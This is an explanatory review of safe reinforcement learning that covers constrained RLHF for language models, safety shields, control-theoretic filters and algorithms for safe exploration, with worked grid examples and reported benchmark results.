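Developers use the same mathematics to train language models to be helpful without being harmful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions serve as the reward. *Safe RLHF* (2023) separates judgements of helpfulness from judgements of harm. A reward model learns which responses people find more helpful, and a cost model learns which they find more harmful. Training alternates between updating the language model and updating the multiplier, to maximise the expected reward while keeping the expected cost within a threshold.

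The details are similar to those for robots. The reward and the cost arrive only at the end of a response, and a running average of the cost model's outputs estimates the expected cost. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that also process images, updates the logarithm of the multiplier instead of the multiplier itself. This keeps the multiplier positive and makes it change faster when it is already large.

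Because the budget limits average cost, low costs on most prompts can offset harmful answers to a few. The cost is also a model's prediction, so a harmful response that the model rates as harmless uses none of the budget.

Later methods change different parts of this scheme. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), HC-RLHF replaces the limit on average cost with a high-confidence guarantee, RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs, and SafeDPO replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning. The 2026 paper's own method leaves the language model's weights unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates text. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty instead of the adjustable multiplier.

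Researchers have also applied constrained training to vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. Trial and error is harder here than with text because, as the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) points out, physical trials are expensive and unsafe exploration has physical consequences. SafeVLA, an early method, adds constraints when fine-tuning these models with reinforcement learning. *VLSA* (2025) criticises this approach for treating safety as a soft objective and not enforcing any limit once the robot is running.

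*ShieldVLA* (2026) also changes the training, but avoids a permanent trade-off between reward and cost. It learns a safety critic, which estimates from camera images whether the robot can remain safe from its current state. Training maximises reward where the robot can remain safe and teaches it to recover near unsafe states. A vision-language model scores the safety of what the cameras show, so people do not have to label each step. On five navigation and manipulation benchmarks, this reduced cumulative safety cost by 57% on average compared with SafeVLA and raised the success rate by 0.13. Both improvements are large, but 43% of SafeVLA's cost remains, and the figure does not show how much harm occurs during training.

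*SafeDojo* (2026) addresses harm during training by moving the trial and error into a learned video model, where collisions cause no damage. The model predicts what the cameras would show after each action and estimates the robot's progress and its risk of collision. The robot's policy learns from these predictions under a cost constraint. The policy's safety therefore depends on the accuracy of the predictions, because a collision that the model fails to predict does not count towards the cost that training keeps within the budget.

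## How does a shield stop an unsafe action, and what must it know?

A shield sits between the agent and the environment and blocks or replaces any action it classifies as unsafe before the action takes effect. It doesn't change the policy. A constrained learning algorithm, by contrast, changes the policy first and measures the new policy's cost afterwards, which is why most of the methods compared above exceeded their budgets during training. A shield gives an untrained agent the same protection as a trained one, because its check doesn't depend on what the agent has learned. The check depends on a description of the environment, and most of the research on shields concerns where that description comes from and what happens if it is wrong.

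### A safety rule turned into a game

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues brought the idea into reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018). Their construction starts from a rule in linear temporal logic, a formal language for describing sequences of events with operators such as "always", "next" and "until". For example, the rule that a robot never enters a pit is written $\mathbf{G}\,\neg\text{pit}$, or "always not pit". The rule must be a safety rule, meaning that any violation shows up after a finite number of steps. A robot violates the pit rule as soon as it enters a pit, whereas "eventually reach the goal" is not a safety rule because a robot that has not yet arrived may still do so.

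A program then translates the rule into a finite automaton, a machine that reads events one at a time and moves between a fixed number of states, one of which marks a violation. The rule about the pit needs only two states. The rule "after visiting the paint store, never enter the clean room" needs a third state to record that the robot has visited the paint store.

The designer also supplies an abstract model of the environment, which lists the states that may follow each action in each state. The model leaves out rewards, probabilities and anything else that has no bearing on the rule. Pairing each state of the model with each state of the automaton gives the positions of a two-player game. The agent picks an action, and an imaginary opponent picks the worst of the outcomes that the model allows. The winning region is the set of positions from which the agent can keep the rule for ever,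 whatever the opponent does. To find it, the program starts with $W_0$, all the positions that don't yet violate the rule, and repeatedly removes those with no safe way on:

$$W_{i+1} = \{\, s \in W_i : \text{some action keeps every possible next position in } W_i \,\}$$

When a pass removes nothing, what remains is the winning region. The shield allows an action only if all its possible outcomes stay inside.

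The grid below has five ordinary cells and a pit.

| A | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| D | E | pit |

The robot can move left, right, up or down, and a move into the outer wall leaves it where it is. Cell E is icy, so any move from E may end in the pit, and the first pass therefore removes E. Cell D slopes towards E, so any move from D may end in E, and the second pass removes D. The third pass removes nothing, because a robot in the top row can always stay there. The shield therefore blocks "down" in A, B and C. In C this prevents an immediate fall. In A, moving down would only take the robot to D, which breaks no rule, but from D it could no longer be sure of avoiding the pit.

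The shield can give the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from, or replace an unsafe action after the agent chooses it. Either way, the shield is safe, because it turns every policy into one that keeps the rule, and maximally permissive, because it never interferes with a policy that already keeps the rule. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) restates both properties in general form.

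These properties hold when the acceptable probability of a violation is zero, which is often too strict. In the corridor, a classical shield leaves the robot only the long route, just as a budget of zero does. If the long route also had a one-in-a-million chance of a crash, the winning region would be empty, and the game could not be used to rank the long route above the short one.

### Shields that allow some risk

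A probabilistic shield uses the transition probabilities that the game ignores. It calculates the lowest probability of an eventual violation that any policy could achieve from each state, $V(s)$, and the lowest that remains achievable after each action, $Q(s,a)$:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \min_a Q(s,a)$$

$V$ is 1 in states that violate the rule. For all other states, the program starts $V$ at 0 and applies the two formulas repeatedly until the values converge.

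Suppose any move from E ends in the pit with probability 0.3, any move from D ends in E with probability 0.5, and the robot otherwise goes where it meant to. The top row has $V = 0$. The best action from both E and D is "up", with a risk of 0.3 from E and $0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.15$ from D. Moving down therefore has a $Q$ of 0.15 in A, 0.3 in B and 1 in C. A shield with a threshold of 0.2 allows the move in A and blocks it in B and C.

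However, the threshold applies to each step separately. If the robot goes down from A ten times to visit D, returning by the safest path each time, it falls into the pit with probability $1 - 0.85^{10}$, or about 80%, even though every move it chose from A met the threshold of 0.2. The calculation of $Q$ assumes that the agent will behave as safely as possible from the next step onwards, but nothing makes it do so.

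Heck and colleagues measured this effect in a standard power-management problem, where a device tries to serve as many requests as possible before its battery runs out. An agent trained only for reward reached a bad state with probability 0.479, above the designers' limit of 0.01. A shield that compared each action's risk with that of the safest action blocked none of the agent's actions, so the probability stayed at 0.479. Another version of the shield uses the ratio of the two risks. When the safest action has no risk, as in all of their test problems, this version blocks every risky action, however the designer sets it.

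Many shields look only a fixed number of steps ahead, which can also be too few to detect a later danger. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested a shield with a 5% risk limit at a crossroads where the agent picks one of two roads and follows it for 100 steps. One road is safe. The other gives more reward, but the agent may slip into an unsafe state. With a look-ahead of up to 75 steps, the shield let the agent take the risky road, and the final policy was unsafe in 40.1% of episodes. With a look-ahead of 100 steps, the policy was unsafe in 0.0% of episodes, and the reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12. Once the agent is on the risky road, it may have no sufficiently safe action left, and the shield then allows any action close to the safest one available.

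### Why a shield cannot be both safe and fully permissive

Even if a shield with a threshold keeps track of the whole episode, it can't always be both safe and maximally permissive, as the classical shield is. Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a problem with only five states in which no shield is both.

The proof uses a robot that a fair coin sends into one of two rooms. In each room, it can choose an action that certainly crashes or one that never does. The limit on the probability of a crash is 0.5, so a policy that crashes in only one of the rooms meets the limit, and a policy that crashes in both does not. If the robot is in the left room and proposes to crash, whether the shield should allow it depends on what the robot would have done in the right room. The shield has no record of that because it didn't happen. A shield that allows the crash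 in both rooms permits the unsafe policy, and a shield that blocks it in either room interferes with a policy that meets the limit.

A shield therefore needs some assumption about the paths the agent did not take. The optimistic shield in the paper assumes that the agent would have been as safe as possible on them. It adds up the risk that the agent has taken beyond the minimum, weighting each step by the probability of getting there:

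$$\text{incurred risk} = \sum_{k} \Pr(h_k)\,\bigl[\,Q(s_k, a_k) - V(s_k)\,\bigr]$$

Here $h_k$ is the history up to step $k$. Once this sum would exceed the limit minus the unavoidable risk at the start, the shield allows only the safest actions. In the left room a crash adds $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$, which is just within the limit, so the shield allows it. It allows a crash in the right room for the same reason. This shield never interferes with a safe policy, but it also allows a policy that always crashes. The pessimistic shield uses the worst case for the other room, so it blocks both crashes. It is safe, but in the experiments it was overly conservative, like the classical shield.

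Some shields fall between the two and make a choice, such as allowing the crash in the left room but never in the right. Heck and colleagues call a shield saturated when it is safe and allowing any further policy would break the limit. They build towards one step by step, starting with a shield that allows only the safest actions. When the agent proposes another action, the shield blocks it. After the episode, a program checks whether allowing that action after that history would keep the worst-case risk within the limit. If so, the shield allows it from the next episode on.

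The shield must wait until the next episode to update. If it updated immediately, it would allow the crash in the left room whenever the robot got there, since that crash alone is within the limit. It would do the same in the right room, so the robot would crash whichever way the coin fell.

The table shows results for agents trained only for reward. "Risk" is the probability of reaching a bad state, and "allowed" is the share of the agent's choices that the shield let through. The classical shield had a risk of zero in every case. The figures for the step-by-step shield come from simulation.

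| Problem | Limit | Risk without a shield | Classical: allowed | Threshold on each step: risk, allowed | Built step by step: risk, allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management | 0.01 | 0.479 | 77.1% | 0.479, 100% | 0.010, 79.0% |
| Power management | 0.2 | 0.479 | 77.1% | 0.479, 100% | 0.062, 87.0% |
| Drone delivery, small | 0.2 | 0.240 | 20.7% | 0.240, 100% | 0.160, 53.8% |
| Drone delivery, large | 0.2 | 0.912 | 16.0% | 0.139, 91.5% | 0.197, 73.3% |

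In the last row, the plain threshold stayed within the limit and interfered less, but its design does not guarantee this, and the same rule did not reduce the risk in the smaller drone problem. The new shield's advantage over the classical shield also varies. At a limit of 0.01 in power management, it let through barely 2 percentage points more of the agent's choices. The new shield was fast enough, handling at least 700 checks per second even on the slowest problem, but it needs exact transition probabilities for every state, and the largest problem had about 87,000 states.

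### Filters from control theory

Control engineers have long used devices that override a controller when the system nears the edge of its safe range. The state of a physical system usually consists of continuous quantities such as position and speed, so a program can't list every state and rule out the unsafe ones, as it could with the positions in a simple game. The methods differ in how they handle this.

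A control barrier function assigns each state a number $h(x)$ that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter lets this number shrink only at a rate proportional to what is left of it:

$$\dot{h}(x) \ge -\alpha\, h(x)$$

For a robot that approaches a wall and can set its speed directly, $h$ can be the distance to the wall. With $\alpha = 1$ per second, the robot may approach at up to 2 metres per second from 2 metres away, and at up to half a metre per second from half a metre away. If the agent chooses a higher speed, the filter substitutes the closest speed that meets the condition. Finding the substitute is usually a small optimisation problem that can be solved quickly even for systems with many variables. Finding a suitable $h$ is harder. A heavy robot can't stop at once, so the designer has to subtract the braking distance from the distance to the wall. For a walking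 robot with many joints and changing contact with the ground, there is no general recipe.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the safe set without needing the designer to guess a function. For every state, it calculates how close the system will come to failure if the controller does its best and the disturbances are as bad as possible. The states with a positive margin are the continuous counterpart of the winning region. The usual method stores these margins on a grid that grows exponentially with the number of state variables (Goodall, 2026, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*). With 100 grid points per variable, two variables need 10,000 values and six need a trillion. A simulated one-legged hopping robot in Goodall's experiments has 11 variables, which would need $10^{22}$ values.

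Model predictive shielding checks each action while the robot runs, by simulating that action followed by a fixed number of steps under a backup controller. If the simulated robot stays safe and ends in a region where the backup can hold it indefinitely, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the backup takes over at once. This method doesn't need to store a grid, but it must run a short simulation before every action. It also blocks actions that lead to states from which this backup can't recover, even if a better controller could.

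According to Goodall, the original method and its main successors either assume known, deterministic dynamics or give up the guarantee. A statistical version handles randomness by sampling many simulated futures from a known model. The smaller the acceptable risk, the more simulations it needs. To be 95% confident that fewer than one run in 10,000 fails, the shield needs about 30,000 simulated runs without a failure for each action it checks.

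### When the model is wrong

Suppose cell B in the grid is also icy, so a robot there may slide down into E, but the designer didn't know. The shield still lets the robot into B. From there it can slide into E and then into the pit, even if the agent chooses only actions that the shield should allow according to its model. The safety proof is valid only for that model, which doesn't match the real grid. This dependence on an accurate model is the main objection to shields, and it applies to the control-theoretic filters as well. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, observe that designers seldom have the exact dynamics that earlier shields require.

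One method builds the shield for a set of models instead of a single one. A program samples each action in each state many times in a simulator and computes an interval that contains each transition probability with high confidence. The shield then assumes the worst probabilities that the intervals allow. If an action causes no crash in ten trials, the 95% interval for its crash probability has an upper end of 31%. The upper end falls to 3.6% after 100 trials without a crash, and to 0.02% after 20,000. In practice the intervals have to be somewhat wider, because they must all contain the true probabilities at once.

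The shield also replaces the threshold at each step with a violation budget for the whole run. At each step, the agent chooses an action and declares how much of the remaining budget it assigns to each possible next state. The worst-case average of these amounts may not exceed the current budget, and no state may get less than its unavoidable risk. In the grid, a robot in A with a budget of 0.2 can go down to D. On the way back up, it has a 0.5 probability of rolling into E and must set aside at least 0.3 for that case, which leaves at most 0.1 for the case where it returns to A. A second trip needs 0.15, so the shield blocks it. If the data show only that the chance of falling from E is between 0.2 and 0.5, the shield must assume 0.5. The first trip then has a risk of 0.25, which exceeds the budget, so the robot must stay in the top row.

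Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy this shield admits is safe and that, under some further conditions, the agent can still earn as much reward as any safe policy could. The two-room example rules out this combination for a shield that observes only actions, but here the agent also declares a budget for each room. Before the coin falls, a robot whose policy is to crash only in the left room assigns a budget of 1 to that room and 0 to the other, which averages 0.5. These budgets give the shield information about the other room that it could not get from actions alone.

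They tested the method on three problems, each in two versions, with between 10 and 20,000 samples per action. Shields built from single best estimates of the probabilities earned high rewards but often missed the required level of safety when the number of samples was small or moderate. The robust shields met that level. They earned less at first, but their rewards approached those of a shield with the true model as the samples increased. In one version of the game Pacman, small samples left the intervals so wide that no shield could be built. Each measurement of safety used only 15 episodes, repeated over three random seeds. A policy that breaks the rule once in 20 episodes has a 46% chance of completing 15 without a violation, so the proof is better evidence than the measurements.

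The proof still requires a simulator that can start from any state and behaves like the real environment. It also requires either a list of the possible transitions or a known minimum for their probabilities, because without one of these, no number of samples can show that a transition never happens.

### Learning the model on the way

Brorholt and colleagues remove the need for a simulator that can start from any state. Their agent begins each episode at the start state, and the program estimates the transition probabilities from what the agent does. The designer supplies only the list of possible transitions. Every 1,000 episodes, the program computes new intervals for the probabilities and uses them to build a new shield.

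This creates a conflict between safety and learning. At the start the intervals are wide, so almost every action looks too risky, and a robust shield blocks even harmless actions before the agent can collect the data that would show they are harmless. Suppose the risk of an action lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses the 30% and blocks the action, so the agent learns nothing more about it. An optimistic shield uses the 10% and lets the agent try the action and learn more about its risk. Brorholt and colleagues use a robust shield by default, but at each step, with probability 0.05, the agent picks at random from all actions, including blocked ones. When they limited these random choices to allowed actions, the agent missed better routes in two of the five test problems.

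With the default settings and a limit of 5%, the policies after training were unsafe in 0.0% of episodes at the crossroads and 3.6% to 4.5% in three other problems. In the fifth, where an aircraft has to avoid another that changes altitude at random, the figure was 8.3%. Updating the shield more often, every 250 episodes, raised it to 12.9%. The likely cause is that the agent visits its first acceptable route most often, so the uncertainty intervals there become narrow and the route looks safer than alternatives the agent has hardly tried. The shield then keeps the agent on that route. Before its first update, the shield has no data and relies mainly on its fallback, so it offers the least protection early in training, when the agent has learned least.

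Goodall combines a learned model with a backup controller, so the robot has a fallback from the first step. The model is a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives each prediction a margin of error, with wider margins where data are scarce. To check an action, the shield predicts the robot's state over the next steps under the backup controller and surrounds each prediction with a region that should contain the true state with high probability. The shield allows the action if every region lies within the safe set and the last lies in an area where the backup controller can keep the robot indefinitely. It calculates the margins with a formula, so it needs no sampling. If each check fails with probability at most 0.0001, a run of 1,000 steps is safe with probability at least 0.9.

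At the end of training, the shielded agent had no measured safety violations in any of ten simulated problems. Constrained Policy Optimization and a Lagrangian method, which don't need a backup controller, had violations in most of them. In one problem, where a robot had to get past an obstacle to reach a target, the Lagrangian agent never completed a safe run. However, the shielded agent sometimes earned much less reward. On a version of the pole-balancing task that rewards a target speed, it earned 30.7, compared with 152 for Constrained Policy Optimization, which was safe in 98% of runs.

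Violations occurred early in training, before the Gaussian process had enough data for its margins to be right. The guarantee assumes that the margins are right and that the true uncertainty roughly follows the bell shape used in the formula. It also assumes a backup controller with a verified region around it, which requires some knowledge of the dynamics. For the hopping robot, Goodall derived the controller from the simulator's equations. The shield intervened at every step, so the learned policy never acted, though the robot stayed upright and collected the full survival reward of 1,000.

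Other methods need no model of transitions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) uses logical rules that give the probability that an action is safe in the current state. The shield multiplies the policy's probability for each action by the action's probability of being safe, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If an agent is equally likely to choose two actions that are 90% and 30% likely to be safe, the shield changes the probabilities of choosing them to 75% and 25%, so the riskier action becomes less likely but remains possible.

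These rules look only one step ahead, so the method also learns to estimate whether a longer manoeuvre, such as driving to the next junction, will be safe throughout. In a simulated city, the method reduced violations during training by 87% compared with the same agent without a shield, and by 83% compared with a Lagrangian version. When the estimates were learned from data collected in an earlier phase, violations were close to zero, excluding any in that phase. In these experiments, the rules were assumed to be correct and the sensors free of noise.

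*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) replaces the model with a learned estimate of the least future cost after each action. The agent carries a budget and divides it among its possible actions. If the total is too high, the shield mixes in the action with the lowest estimated cost. This allows the random policies that a classical shield forbids. In the corridor, the robot can assign 0.2 to the short route and 0 to the long one, and take the short route a quarter of the time. The limit holds only on average, and it depends on the accuracy of the estimate. If the estimate for the short route is 0.1 instead of 0.2, the shield lets the robot take it half the time, and the robot crashes twice as often as the budget allows.

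More data from one task can make a shield less safe in the next. Suppose a delivery robot's wheels slip with probability 1% on the dry floors where it was tested and 5% on a wet floor in a new building. After ten trials without a slip, the confidence interval for the slip probability extends up to 31%, so it happens to include the wet floor's value. After 20,000 trials, the interval runs from about 0.9% to 1.1%, and a shield built on it will allow actions that are five times as risky on the wet floor as it calculates. The statistical guarantee applies only to the floors where the samples were collected. To protect the robot's first run on the wet floor, the designer has to include such floors in the set of models beforehand, which makes the shield more cautious on dry ones, or use a shield that infers how slippery the floor is as the robot moves.

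## Can an agent learn without breaking its constraints on the way?

A shield protects a learning agent from outside. The learning algorithm itself can also be careful about which policies it tries. Such an algorithm produces a sequence of policies $\pi_1, \pi_2, \ldots, \pi_K$, and Ni and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, define safe exploration as the requirement that every one of them is feasible:

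$$J_c(\pi_k) \le d \quad \text{for every } k = 1, \ldots, K$$

The algorithm learns from random data, so it can't guarantee that it will never break a constraint while learning. The usual guarantee is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy it uses during learning satisfies the constraints.

An agent that learns in a simulator needs only its final policy to be safe, but one that learns on a real machine also acts on every earlier policy, so those must be safe too. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) gives this as the main reason reinforcement learning was rarely used on physical systems outside universities. A self-driving car that tries random actions will almost certainly crash before it learns to drive. But the car has to try new actions to improve, and the review *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021)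 describes exploration as choosing inputs with unpredictable consequences to learn what they do.

Some algorithms are proven to have an average violation per episode that shrinks over time, which is a weaker guarantee than safe exploration. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) lists several whose total violation over $K$ episodes can grow in proportion to $\sqrt{K}$. If the constant of proportionality is 1, the total rises from 100 after 10,000 episodes to 1,000 after a million, even though the average per episode falls from 0.01 to 0.001. The measure is also lenient, because episodes below the limit offset episodes above it.

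Safe exploration in this sense still permits some harm, because the budget limits only the expected cost. Methods that expand a safe set aim to meet stricter constraints that apply at each state.

### Growing a safe set

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) defines safety as the ability to get back to where you were. Its example is someone learning to fly a model helicopter, who lifts it just off the ground, puts it down, and repeats this a few times before going higher. A crashed helicopter can't take off again, but most exploration algorithms of the time assumed that an agent could reach any state from any other, and so could recover from any mistake.

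Their agent has a belief, a probability distribution over the ways the environment might behave. A policy is safe at level $p$ if an agent that follows it until recalled at a random moment then gets home with probability at least $p$, averaged over the belief. The agent must use the same return policy in every environment it considers possible. If one of two exits leads home and the other is a trap, an agent that can't tell them apart gets home half the time, even though a way home certainly exists.

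Averaging the belief into a single model is simpler but can hide the danger. Suppose a robot must climb a ramp to get home, and the ramp is either always climbable or never climbable, with equal probability. In the averaged model, each attempt succeeds half the time, so a robot that keeps trying always gets home, but in the real environment it is stranded with probability 0.5.

Deciding whether any safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known for the general case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. It starts from the averaged model and subtracts a penalty wherever the outcome of an action is uncertain. They tested it on a simulated rover that explored a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars for 15,000 steps, and scored each run by how much it reduced uncertainty about the terrain. Ordinary exploration soon got the rover stuck in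 a crater and scored 3,214. Safe exploration was impossible at a safety level of 1, but it scored 7,680 at 0.98, 12,660 at 0.90 and 35,975 at 0.70. The constraint improved exploration because a stuck rover learns nothing more, though among the safe settings, those that accepted more risk scored higher.

Moldovan and Abbeel argued that safety is a property of policies, since the same state can be part of a safe policy and an unsafe one, so they did not keep a list of safe states. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) kept the requirement of a way back but used a list of safe states, which takes less computation. Its algorithm, SafeMDP, starts with a few states that the designer knows to be safe and adds others as it gathers evidence that they are safe.

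Each state $s$ has an unknown safety value $f(s)$, which must not fall below a threshold $f_{\min}$. The agent can judge states it has never visited because $f$ is smooth, changing by at most $L$ per unit of distance. From its measurements, a Gaussian process (the statistical model with margins of error that Goodall's shield also uses) gives a lower bound $\ell(s')$ on the value of each state $s'$ in the safe set. The algorithm then certifies a new state $s$ if

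$$\ell(s') - L \cdot \text{distance}(s, s') \ge f_{\min}$$

For example, let the threshold be 0 and $L$ be 0.5 per metre. If a state has a lower bound of 1.2, the agent can certify every state within 2.4 metres of it. If further measurements raise the bound to 1.6, the radius grows to 3.2 metres. The agent can then take measurements near the new edge and extend the set again.

The agent may visit a certified state only if it can reach that state in one step from the current safe set and return to the set through certified states. Among the states that meet these conditions and might help enlarge the set, the agent takes the shortest safe path to the one whose value is most uncertain.

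Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent never enters an unsafe state and, after a finite number of measurements, has found every state that any algorithm with the same information could safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy. These states don't include safe areas that can be reached only through unsafe ones, so a rover on a plateau surrounded by cliffs will never explore the next plateau, even if it is safe.

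They also tested the method on Martian terrain, in an area of 120 by 70 metres with a hill and a crater. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, and they set the safety threshold at 25. SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 iterations without an unsafe action. When they removed the requirement that the rover always have a way back, it got stuck. When they removed the safety threshold, the rover crossed the edge of the crater and eventually attempted an unsafe move. A version that measured the most uncertain safe state, whether or not this could enlarge the safe set, stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area.

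The proof doesn't cover this experiment, which used much narrower margins of error than the proof requires. For a failure probability of 5%, the theorem's formula gives margins of about 90 standard deviations at the first measurement, even if the term for how much the measurements can reveal is only 1. The experiment used about 1.4 standard deviations. At that width, a move that only just passes the test has about an 8% chance of being below the threshold, even if the statistical model is right. The 5 degrees between the threshold and the rover's real limit provided some extra protection. SafeMDP also assumes that the agent knows exactly where each action leads and is uncertain only about which places are safe.

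Berkenkamp and colleagues dropped the assumption that the transitions are known. Their agent has a rough model of a physical system and learns the model's errors with a Gaussian process. The safe set is a region of attraction, the set of states from which the current policy brings the system back to a goal, such as a pendulum standing upright. They find it using a Lyapunov function $v(x)$, which is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere, like the height of a ball in a bowl. If the policy lowers $v$ at every step from all states where $v$ is at most $c$, a system that starts in one of these states stays among them and eventually reaches the goal.

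The algorithm changes the policy to improve performance, then looks for the largest $c$ for which $v$ falls throughout the region $v \le c$, even under the worst prediction within the margins of error. Within this region, it looks for the action whose effect is most uncertain among those sure to keep the next state in the region. Suppose $c = 4$ and an action should lead to a state with $v = 3.2$. If the margin of error is 0.5, $v$ can be at most 3.7 and the agent may try the action. If the margin is 1, $v$ could reach 4.2 and the agent must wait for more data. After each experiment the policy takes over again and, because the state is still in the region, brings $v$ back down.

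In a simulation, the agent learned to balance a pendulum whose motor was too weak to recover from large angles. Its starting controller came from a model with too little mass and no friction, and worked only in a small region. After 50 measurements, the certified region was larger and still inside the true one, control had improved, and the pendulum had never fallen. However, the test used narrower margins than the theory requires. The method also checks states on a grid, so its computation grows with the number of state variables as it does in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, and the pendulum has only two.

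### Optimism about reward, pessimism about cost

The second approach doesn't need smoothness. It uses the unspent part of the cost budget to pay for experiments.

Suppose the corridor robot knows that the long route never crashes and knows nothing about the short one. A crash has a cost of 1, so the short route's expected cost is at most 1. The robot can therefore take the short route in one episode out of 20 and stay within the budget of 0.05, however dangerous that route is. Once data from these trips show that the crash probability is at most 0.4, the robot can take the short route in one episode out of eight. As the upper bound approaches the true value of 0.2, the share approaches a quarter, which is the share under the best feasible policy. Every policy the robot uses along the way stays within the budget as long as the upper bounds are correct.

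Pessimism about cost keeps the robot safe but gives it no reason to try the short route. Optimism about reward provides that reason. The robot treats each action as if it earned the highest reward consistent with the data, so actions it has rarely tried get high reward estimates. It then tries them as often as the pessimistic cost estimate allows.

OptPess-LP, the algorithm of Liu and colleagues, applies both principles to problems with many states. After $n(s,a)$ trials of action $a$ in state $s$, it adjusts the average observed reward $\hat r$ and cost $\hat c$:

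$$\tilde r = \hat r + \alpha \sqrt{\frac{Z}{n(s,a)}}, \qquad \tilde c = \hat c + (1 + HS)\sqrt{\frac{Z}{n(s,a)}}$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, $S$ is the number of states, and $Z$ is a logarithmic term that grows with the size of the problem and the number of episodes. Both adjustments shrink as the agent collects more data. The second includes $HS$ because the agent is also uncertain about where its actions lead.

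The algorithm needs a starting policy whose expected cost $c_0$ is below the budget $d$. It follows only this policy until the pessimistic estimate of the policy's cost falls below the midpoint between $c_0$ and $d$. From then on, before each episode, it picks the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is within the budget. The best policy may be missing from this set for a long time because its pessimistic cost is too high, so the weight $\alpha$ is large enough to make the chosen policy's optimistic reward at least as high as the best policy's true reward. Liu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, OptPess-LP never exceeds the budget, and that the total reward it gives up while learning grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{K}$, apart from logarithmic factors.

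*DOPE* (2021) adds a second kind of optimism. It plans with the transition model that predicts the best result among those consistent with the data, while remaining pessimistic about the constraint. In the first episodes, the margins of error can be so wide that no policy meets the constraint under these pessimistic estimates, so DOPE also starts with a safe baseline policy. DOPE+, which Yu and colleagues published in 2025, uses tighter estimates of both cost and reward.

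The guarantee is weaker if the designer knows that a safe policy exists but not what it is. For this case, Liu and colleagues propose a second algorithm, which raises a Lagrange multiplier after violations and starts with a stricter budget that it gradually relaxes. The agent exceeds the real budget in early episodes, but its total violation stays below a fixed limit however long it runs. That limit can be large because it grows at least with the fourth power of the episode length and the third power of the number of states.

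### What learning safely costs

Ni and Kamgarpour compare how many samples each method needs to find a nearly optimal policy in a single task while exploring safely throughout, without earlier training on other tasks. Their formulas for these counts leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so they are useful for comparing methods but don't predict the actual number of samples.

| Method | Samples needed, up to constants and logarithms |
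|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | $\xi^{-2}\,\epsilon^{-2}\,(1-\gamma)^{-7}\,S^3 A$ |
| DOPE | $\xi^{-2}\,\epsilon^{-2}\,(1-\gamma)^{-7}\,S^2 A$ |
| DOPE+ | $\xi^{-2}\,\epsilon^{-2}\,(1-\gamma)^{-6}\,S^2 A$ |
| LB-SGD | $\epsilon^{-6}\,(1-\gamma)^{-22}$ (dependence on $\xi$ unclear) |

- $\epsilon$ is the accepted shortfall in reward compared with the best feasible policy.
- $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions.
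- $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the number of steps over which rewards and costs matter. At $\gamma = 0.9$ it is 10.
- $\xi$ is the safety margin of the starting policy, the amount by which its expected cost is below the budget, or $d - c_0$.

LB-SGD, an earlier method by Ni and Kamgarpour, adjusts the policy directly without learning a model of the environment, so its formula doesn't contain the number of states. Their 2026 paper is inconsistent about the rest of the formula. The introduction gives $\epsilon^{-6}$, while a later remark gives $\min\{\xi^{-6}, \epsilon^{-6}\}(1-\gamma)^{-22}$. The remark implies that once $\epsilon$ is smaller than $\xi$, reducing it further doesn't increase the result, which contradicts the introduction. Taking the larger of the two terms would make more sense, so the remark may contain a misprint. With either term, the result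 grows very steeply with the horizon, and at $\gamma = 0.9$ the factor $(1-\gamma)^{-22}$ alone is $10^{22}$.

For the other three methods, the number of samples grows with the inverse square of the safety margin. One example is a grid of 49 cells with four actions, $\gamma = 0.9$, rewards of at most 1 per step, and an accepted shortfall of 1 out of a possible total of 10. The DOPE+ formula gives about 38 billion samples for a margin of 0.5 and about 3.8 trillion for a margin of 0.05. In either case, DOPE would need ten times as many samples as DOPE+, and OptPess-LP would need 490 times as many.

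The corridor example shows how a small safety margin slows learning. If the only policy known to be safe crashes in 4% of episodes, only 0.01 of the 0.05 budget is left for experiments. The robot can then try an unknown route in about one episode out of 96, instead of the one out of 20 it could try if the safe policy never crashed. It also needs more precise estimates before OptPess-LP lets it try anything. For a run of a million episodes with $\delta = 0.05$, the formula for the pessimistic cost keeps the robot on its starting policy for about 130,000 episodes when the margin is 0.05. When the margin is 0.01, it would need 3.2 million, so the robot stays within its crash budget for the whole run but never leaves its starting policy or learns anything useful.

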